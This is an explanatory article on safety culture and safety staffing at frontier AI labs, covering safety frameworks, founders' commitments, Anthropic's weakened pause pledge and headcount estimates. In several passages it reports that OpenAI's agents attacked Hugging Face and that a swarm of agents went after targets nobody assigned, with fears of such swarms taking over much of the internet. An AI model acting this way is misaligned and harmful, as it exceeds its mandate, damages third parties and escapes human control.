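# Organisational culture and safety staffing at frontier AI labs

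## What counts as safety work and safety culture at an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The leaders of these labs say the technology could do serious harm as well as good, and they employ safety staff, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce that harm. The influence of safety work depends partly on staff numbers and budgets and partly on culture, meaning the habits and priorities that determine what happens when a safety check would delay other work. Outsiders see little of this directly, because most testing happens on the company's own computers before a model's public release, and most of the testers work for the company.

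### The main labs

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation still controls the company and held 26% of it in October 2025, when Microsoft held roughly 27% and staff and other investors held the rest.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021 as a breakaway from OpenAI. Its seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Its shares started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon owns close to 11% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, nearly 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). But the founders keep just over half of the votes through one special share.

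Alphabet also wholly owns Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other AI research team, in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students founded Meta as Facebook in 2004. It is a listed company, and Zuckerberg controls it through shares with extra votes. Musk founded xAI in 2023. It became a subsidiary of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and has since traded as SpaceXAI and then as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

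### Five kinds of safety work

Alignment research is work on making a model behave as its developers and users intend. For example, a researcher might check whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests it is being tested, or look for a training method that rewards honest answers over pleasing ones. The field usually includes interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Olah leads interpretability research at Anthropic.

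Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Biologists and security specialists write tasks, run the model on them, and compare the results with what a person could manage without it. Good alignment does not remove this risk, because a model that perfectly follows its user's intentions will also help a user who intends harm.

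Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and access limits that reduce misuse of a deployed model. The engineers who build them work alongside investigators who look for abuse in how customers use the model, and this work continues for as long as the model is available. Information security staff protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards. Policy staff draft the company's rules on acceptable risk and use, write up test results for the public and deal with governments.

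Counts of safety staff differ so much because the boundaries of safety work are unclear. An engineer who trains a model to refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe is clearly doing safety work. It is less clear whether to count a colleague who uses the same methods to make the model follow formatting instructions, which also brings its behaviour closer to what users intend. Security engineers are another borderline case, because any software company would employ them. A lab that wants a large number can include all of these people, and a critic who wants a small one can leave most of them out, without either saying anything false.

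### From training to release

In pre-training, the first stage, researchers train the model on an enormous body of text and code over weeks or months. Safety staff have only a few jobs at this stage, but must do them early. Someone must decide which hazardous material to leave out of the data, and the security team must secure the machines before the weights are worth stealing. Evaluators can run quick tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model that engineers save during training.

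In post-training, which comes next, the company teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools and turn down some requests. Alignment researchers do much of their applied work at this stage, and they compete for computing time with colleagues who want to make the model better at programming or mathematics. Each round of post-training can change the model's behaviour, so test results from one checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

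Evaluators want something close to the final model. They often also want a version without the training to refuse, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. Some tests take minutes, but those that need human experts to grade long answers, or a comparison group of people working without the model, take weeks. The safeguards engineers wait for the results to learn which dangers to filter for, and once they have built the filters, somebody has to attack them to see whether they work. Senior managers have what they need to decide on a release only after this work is done. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, oversees safety and security practices across the company. Policy staff publish a system card, which describes the model and its tests. A lab may open the model to a small group before everyone else. This is called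 iterative deployment when it is a deliberate policy of releasing in steps and correcting problems as use reveals them.

Evaluators wait for the people who train the model, the safeguards team waits for the evaluators, and the sales staff wait for all of them. If training runs three weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, testing and safeguards lose those three weeks because they are the only steps left to shorten. This is an inference from the order of the work, not a finding about any one lab. Companies can reduce the problem by testing early checkpoints and building filters in parallel, or they can delay the launch. Whether a company does any of this is one of the more informative things an outsider can learn about it.

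A review before release also doesn't cover earlier use inside the company. Staff commonly use a new model for weeks before customers get it, and a stolen copy or a model that misbehaves on internal systems can do damage during that time.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed within a year, and Meta and xAI issued theirs in 2025. Each framework names a few areas of danger, typically biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each area it sets one or more thresholds, such as the point at which a model gives real help to a novice trying to make a known pathogen. The company evaluates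 whether a model has reached a threshold, and if it has, the company must take certain precautions, such as tighter security for the weights or stronger safeguards before release. The precautions increase as models become more capable. The weakness is that the company writes the policy, checks its own compliance and can change the policy while it is developing a model. Deciding what counts as "real help to a novice" also takes judgement, and the people who decide know that a positive answer would require the company to take further precautions.

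### Safety culture

A written framework does not guarantee that people will follow it when doing so is inconvenient. The nuclear industry faced this problem after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident that year, but did not say exactly what it meant. Five years later, the panel's *Safety Culture* (1991), published by the IAEA, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its members which ensure that plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 definition, given in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a radiological protection glossary entry, is broader. It covers "protection and safety" in general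 and no longer mentions nuclear plants. Applying the idea to AI labs extends it further than the IAEA did.

The panel expected every operator to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already". Its answer was that attitudes are invisible but leave visible traces, and much of the 1991 report is a list of traces to look for. Several carry over to an AI lab with hardly a change of wording:

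- a written policy under which safety can override production and project schedules
- an internal unit that checks safety practice independently and reports to senior management
- enough experienced staff to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure"
- rewards that do not depend on output alone
- penalties mild enough that nobody has a reason to hide a mistake

The panel also suggested listening to how managers talk to staff when safety reasons delay a plant's restart. The equivalent at an AI lab is a postponed launch.

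In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) called the definition a "motherhood" statement, one that gives an ideal but no means of reaching it. He argued that managers have little power over adults' values but can change an organisation's practices, and that an effective safety culture develops from those practices. He named four components that together produce what he called an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of what could make it fail.

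The foundation of a safety culture is a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. Reason drew on airline schemes to list what makes them willing: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, a receiving department with no power to punish, quick and useful feedback, and an easy form. An outsider can find out whether a lab has such a channel and who runs it. The lab's published incident reports may also show whether the first warning came from an employee or a victim. The number of reported incidents is harder to interpret, because it can rise with either better reporting or worse safety. Having a channel also achieves little by itself. Reason cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a new reporting scheme brought more suggestions from the workforce but no significant fall in the accident rate. After the researchers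 trained people to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, though accidents were as frequent as before.

People report problems only if they expect fair treatment, which is why organisations need a just culture. In Reason's view, sabotage and recklessness still deserve punishment, and staff should know beforehand what counts as unacceptable. For less clear cases, he recommended asking whether another person with similar training and experience would probably have acted any differently in the same position (the substitution test). If not, blame is pointless. At a lab, the visible evidence of a just culture is what happened to employees who made a serious mistake or raised an unwelcome concern, and whether their contracts left them free to talk about it afterwards. This evidence is limited, because employers seldom explain a dismissal in public and the dismissed person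 knows only part of the reason.

In a flexible culture, whoever on the spot knows the task best takes over authority from the normal hierarchy during a crisis or a period of very fast work, and the hierarchy resumes it afterwards. A lab has this flexibility if the head of evaluations, or a security engineer on a night shift, can stop a training run or a launch without first persuading a vice-president. A published policy that names who holds this power is some evidence of it, but a case in which someone used the power and kept their job is stronger evidence.

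Reason's remaining component is a learning culture, which means being able to draw the right conclusions from safety data and being willing to make large changes when the data show they are needed. After an incident, a company usually promises something, and a year later an outsider can check whether it changed a test, a team or a release rule, or only the wording of a document.

The effect of safety culture on safety is less certain than the term's popularity suggests. Reason pointed out that in 1995 the risk to passengers differed by a factor of 42 between the world's safest and least safe airlines, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He thought culture was the most likely main cause. He granted that national and company resources also matter, but he offered no measurement that separates their effect from that of culture. The four components are best used as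 a list of things to check, and a lab that has all of them may still have accidents.

### Kinds of evidence and how they mislead

Company statements are the most plentiful source, but many contain nothing that can be checked. OpenAI, for example, describes its own arrangement as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" without saying how it measures strength. Some statements are also made to sell something. Anthropic introduced itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks on the website for its share offering, so that description was at least partly sales material. The offering closed at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Statements become useful when they are specific and dated. For example, a later system card can show whether a company kept a promise to run a given test before each release.

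Staff testimony is the most direct evidence of daily work, and often the only way to learn that a lab cut a test short to meet a launch date. It is also one-sided, because people who resign in protest write about their experience, while people who are content or just tired mostly do not. A former employee may have a grievance and may have seen only one team. Current employees often hold shares in the company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Anonymity protects the speaker but makes the claim hard to check, and Reason noted that some managers dismiss anonymous reports as the work of "disaffected troublemakers". Anonymity is a reason to look for a second witness, but it is not evidence for or against the report.

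Good reporters ask the company for its reply, but press coverage still follows conflict, so a team's breakup is more likely to make news than its completed evaluations. Journalists also report motives they cannot test. For example, WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders left OpenAI because they were concerned it was not on a path to develop AI safely. That may well be right, but only the founders can confirm it.

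Outside research and campaign groups sometimes grade several labs on the same questions, which makes the labs easier to compare. The graders rely mostly on published documents and questionnaires that the companies fill in themselves, so a high score may reflect good disclosure more than good practice. A lab that publishes an embarrassing test result can score lower than one that never ran the test. Graders also choose and weight the questions according to their own view of which dangers matter.

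These sources err in different directions, so a claim is more credible when two sources with opposite interests agree on it. For example, a company might announce that it delayed a model for further testing, and an employee who later left on bad terms might remember the same delay.

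## How do missions and founders frame the labs' safety commitments?

The labs' founding texts differ widely in how easily an outsider could tell that a company had broken its commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic each specified circumstances in which they would stop or hold back, and each has since published weaker commitments. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta describe aims so broad that almost any conduct would fit them.

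### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. It also states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. A fiduciary duty is ordinarily a legal duty of care and loyalty, but humanity cannot take OpenAI to court, so in practice the company's own leaders judge whether they have fulfilled it.

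The Charter's most specific promise is that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI left itself to decide whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter also includes a reason to race, because OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

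OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a constraint that helped align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and in April 2026 it published new principles without the clause (Euronews, 2026). Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* described the new position on competition as a complete reversal. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted that the new principles put more weight on economic benefits, including a promise of "universal prosperity". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company has not clearly revoked the clause.

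The press also reported a change to OpenAI's mission statement, but this is weaker evidence than the missing clause, which was a promise to make a sacrifice. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the company had removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found the change in the 2024 version, which OpenAI had cut to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. That sentence closely matches the 2018 Charter's mission, which doesn't contain "safely" either.

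### Anthropic's founding account

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the company's fullest early explanation of why it exists. The founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within a decade, and they weren't confident that this would go well. They granted that such predictions have usually been wrong, "often laughably so".

They also believed that useful safety research needs the largest models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers would also need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could produce convincing proof. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the release of dangerous systems, but said that a lab that was too cautious would end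 up studying models far behind the frontier. As an example of restraint, it said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and begun to release it only after the gap to the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic made two promises in this document that others could later check. It planned to publish commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate both the models and their safety. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. Its role would then be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic said it would act as though it might be in that scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

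Training a model past the threshold without the safeguards would clearly break the first promise, and hiding evidence of danger would break the second. Anthropic itself decides which scenario it is in. It warned that the signs of danger might be sudden and hard to spot, so failing to recognise them is harder to call a breach.

Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, found it unpersuasive because Anthropic says nothing about incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to go faster, and that the company gave no reason to expect other labs to pay attention to its safety work. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the claim that Anthropic's leaders privately gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later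 released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. In *Core views*, Anthropic did not pledge to stay behind. It wrote only that it kept most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress, so the charge depends mostly on conversations that outsiders cannot check.

### The aims of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Musk gave xAI the aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. In an open letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. He added that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

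None of the three specifies an event that would make the company stop or wait. A critic could call a launch irresponsible, but the company could reply that it understands "responsibly" differently, and nobody outside has the authority to settle the matter. The labs' frontier safety frameworks are a better place to look for promises that someone could check.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

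Anthropic's leaders think the technology is dangerous and build it anyway. The company has called this "a calculated bet", in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes in order to mock it, pointing to Anthropic's work with the US military. The argument behind the bet has two premises and a conclusion:

- **Inevitability:** somebody will build powerful AI whether or not a careful developer takes part.
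- **Better hands:** the world does better with a careful developer at the frontier than with a careless one in its place.
- **Conclusion:** a careful developer should compete at the frontier.

Jacob Coxon rejected this reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

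His claims were narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) noted that he did not call the safety work at either company fake. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would cut corners in the future. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, a short time to learn how a company makes decisions. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as openly.

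People still working at Anthropic confirmed part of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that he and his colleagues do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a follow-up reported in Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), he rated the threat from present models as low and said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

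Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, whose typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The Next Web noted that many serious researchers give much lower figures, some of them effectively zero. The exchange is good evidence of what senior people at Anthropic believe, but little evidence of whether they are right. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

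#### Will somebody build it anyway?

The premise that AI development is inevitable would hold if Anthropic alone gave up, because OpenAI and others would presumably carry on. It is much less secure if the leading labs and their governments could agree to slow down together. Coxon thought such agreements between US labs had become more viable after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. He doubted that they would be enough to prevent a global race, and said that preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He also told Axios that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive inside the labs and helped to justify pushing ahead.

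Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. In his view, slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that current models are much more useful to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

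An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps to pace AI development. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start on voluntary standards at once, because laws take time.

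Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who can verify a slowdown but do not cause one. The steps that would cause one depend on other companies and on governments. The first official reactions were discouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump said no and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. For now, this supports the inevitability premise.

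However, Amodei may not rely mainly on the premise that others would build AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable on three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the first ground applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and he wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. If Amodei would not, then the fact that others would build AI anyway is not his only reason for building it.

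#### Does a careful developer improve the outcome?

Amodei describes Anthropic's influence on other labs as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts staff and customers, and competitors copy it to avoid losing them. He wrote that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, but public events partly support it. Other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and Altman promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators soon after the September essay.

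Mowshowitz wrote, though, that by November the labs were giving evaluators some access but not the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also thinks that other companies copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions, and that even the best current precautions are far from adequate.

Hubinger's reply bears most on this premise, which compares two developers and can be true even if both are dangerous. If the most careful lab has no plan for aligning superintelligence, its lead somewhat improves the world's chance of an outcome that nobody knows how to secure. Coxon concluded that trying to solve alignment at racing speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

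#### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if both premises hold, a careful developer that competes makes the race faster. Amodei concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. His conclusion therefore also assumes that Anthropic's good influence on other labs outweighs the speed it adds. He offers the company's track record in support, but neither he nor his critics have measured either effect.

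The alternative to competing is to leave and warn people. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz describes a dispute with another blogger, Scott Alexander, over this choice. Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. He argues that survival would then depend partly on people in the labs who take alignment seriously, and that a campaign persuading them to quit would remove them. Mowshowitz answers that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that public resignations obviously do raise the alarm. The two disagree mainly about how likely a global pause is and how much safety staff can achieve without one.

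### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

The frontier argument also limits what a lab can promise, because a company that believes it must stay at the front cannot easily commit to stopping while others continue. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of this limit.

Anthropic turned the commitments planned in *Core views* into its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Originally, the policy required Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over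 a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which lay out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

The reasoning follows from the premise that the technology is inevitable. If one lab stops while a close competitor continues, the world still gets the same technology, and the lab that stopped loses its influence over how it is built. Anthropic said in 2023 that its board would have to approve any change to its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Outsiders would therefore be consulted, but the decision would rest with the company that the policy was supposed to restrain.

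The new terms make a breach much harder to spot. Under the old ones, an outsider needed to know whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready. Now the outsider must also know how far ahead Anthropic is and how large a lead it considers significant. Alberto describes the frontier as a contest dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two stay close, neither has a significant lead, and the condition for a pause may never be met. The change may also give Anthropic a reason to speed up, since it would need a lead before stopping. Both points are inferences from the terms. Anthropic did pause some training later in 2026 while it investigated incidents involving its models.

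Nathan Calvin, a lawyer known for his work at the AI policy group Encode, included the change in a list of decisions he thought were at odds with the company's image. The list, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes a second, weaker framework that places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, where he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

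Amodei answered Calvin with his own list, saying that Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model, filtered biological content aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for its mission. But Anthropic made these decisions case by case, while the old pledge was meant to settle one decision before the pressure came.

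In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would still stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei did not explain how the company would find this out. This version of the promise depends on Anthropic's leaders changing their minds, which nobody outside the company can observe.

### How founders influence culture

Founders shape a lab's culture partly by choosing who joins it. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of a particular responsible practice. Hiring this way brings in people who already take the danger seriously, and Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that this affects the culture. Both labs have ambitious missions, but he found the stakes well understood only at Anthropic. This is one person's account, and he knew one company far better than the other.

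One drawback of hiring for belief is that staff who are sure their own company is the responsible one may find it hard to conclude that it should stop. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may name the practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Shared values also do not remove commercial pressure. Gizmodo reported that when Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions there.

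Founders also explain to staff how the mission applies to awkward decisions. In July 2025 *WIRED* published an internal message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators, but argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He was again using the frontier argument, here to justify accepting a drawback that the company had earlier wanted to avoid. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI". Rituals and memos like these probably reach more employees than a charter does, but outsiders learn of them mainly through leaks.

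Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz read the same essay partly as positioning for Anthropic. According to Alberto, some readers likewise took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of the company's share offering, though a warning can be sincere and still help the business.

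When a lab's leaders warn about AI risk, they make it easier for employees to speak in the same terms. Hubinger and Marks both discussed human extinction under their own names while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. This reflects well on Anthropic's culture, since many employers would discourage it. But a risk estimate does not commit anyone to anything. Hubinger named no probability at which Anthropic would have to stop, and employees can get used to a frightening number and carry on as before.

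### The founders compared

Amodei has made the most specific promises of the five best-known leaders, which is one reason critics can point to one that he withdrew. He is mainly concerned with how carefully and how fast a lab builds a model. Altman is more concerned with who has access to it. Euronews quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. On this view, releasing a model widely is a safety measure, and delay carries risks of its own. This view fits both OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment and its interest in selling the product.

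In September 2026 Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. According to Nolan, OpenAI had begun training a model on 28 August that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. This training is compatible with Altman's statement, because Amodei's proposal does not require anyone to halt training, but it shows that endorsing pacing commits a company to little.

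Hassabis also expressed support for the essay, Alberto reports. In 2023 he, Altman and Amodei had signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. He and his co-author cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Anthropic weakened its own pledge a year later on similar grounds.

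Musk's actions differ the most from his words. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year. He responded to Amodei with "Dario is right" but outlined no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address models that misbehave inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

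Alberto does not list Zuckerberg among the leaders who back the essay. In 2017 Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and his 2025 letter included a few sentences on safety in an otherwise optimistic account of what people would do with superintelligence. He has promised less than the other leaders, so there is less to hold him to. A Meta employee who thinks a launch is too risky cannot cite the founder's own warnings, as an Anthropic employee could.

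## How many people work on safety, and with what resources?

A lab needs staff and computing power to keep its safety commitments, but the labs publish little about either. The available headcounts come from a newspaper columnist, a court witness, former and unnamed employees, and a tally of the whole field, and each source counted a different set of people.

### The available counts

The broadest estimate of safety staffing at the labs comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column published in March 2026, which Mint also ran in full as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The labs declined to give Olson staff numbers, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The column estimates that 373 people work full time on safe and trustworthy AI across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and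 xAI, out of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000. That is at most 3.4%, though Olson didn't publish a percentage.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people who do safety-related work, including alignment, security and stopping chatbots from harming users' mental health. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Including bug hunters inflates the share because many of them are not employees. But the firm also missed anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety, and nobody outside the labs can tell which error is larger.

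OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of Anthropic staff whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. xAI didn't reply.

A figure from OpenAI's own side came out in court, during Musk's lawsuit against the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified about its safety groups, and Hayden Field's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a post in The Verge's live coverage, recorded the total in its headline. Kolter described five groups:

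- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which handles the Preparedness Framework
- alignment
- model policy, which writes the specification of how models should behave
- teams that carry out investigations

Kolter's number is hard to reconcile with Glass.ai's. Besides the 119 people at Anthropic, Glass.ai found 254 at the other three labs. If 200 of them worked at OpenAI, only 54 worked at Google DeepMind and xAI combined, which is few given that one of them told Olson it had "an extensive team". Glass.ai probably found fewer than 200 at OpenAI, which would make its total too low by Kolter's definition.

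Other counts are much narrower. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the long-term dangers of very capable systems, while Kolter's count of 200 two years later included those who build guardrails for current products, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much OpenAI's safety work grew.

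xAI had the smallest team on record. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, cited two unnamed people who said that the company's AI safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the company's chatbot, Grok. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people. A few senior leaders at xAI shared responsibility for product safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in December. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

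According to a September 2025 count, about 1,100 full-time equivalents work on AI safety across the field, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same compiler had estimated 400 in 2022. The compiler searched for AI safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. Readers pointed out that this method omits academics who do safety research outside safety organisations and overcounts staff at some broad research institutes. The count lists 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind.

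None of these counts covers the Chinese developers. The 2025 list includes several Chinese research and policy groups with a few dozen people in total, but not companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. These companies may employ many safety staff or hardly any.

### How the boundary changes the share

The share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety would fall if the company grew without hiring more safety staff. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff is 4.4% of 4,500 and would be 2.5% of 8,000.

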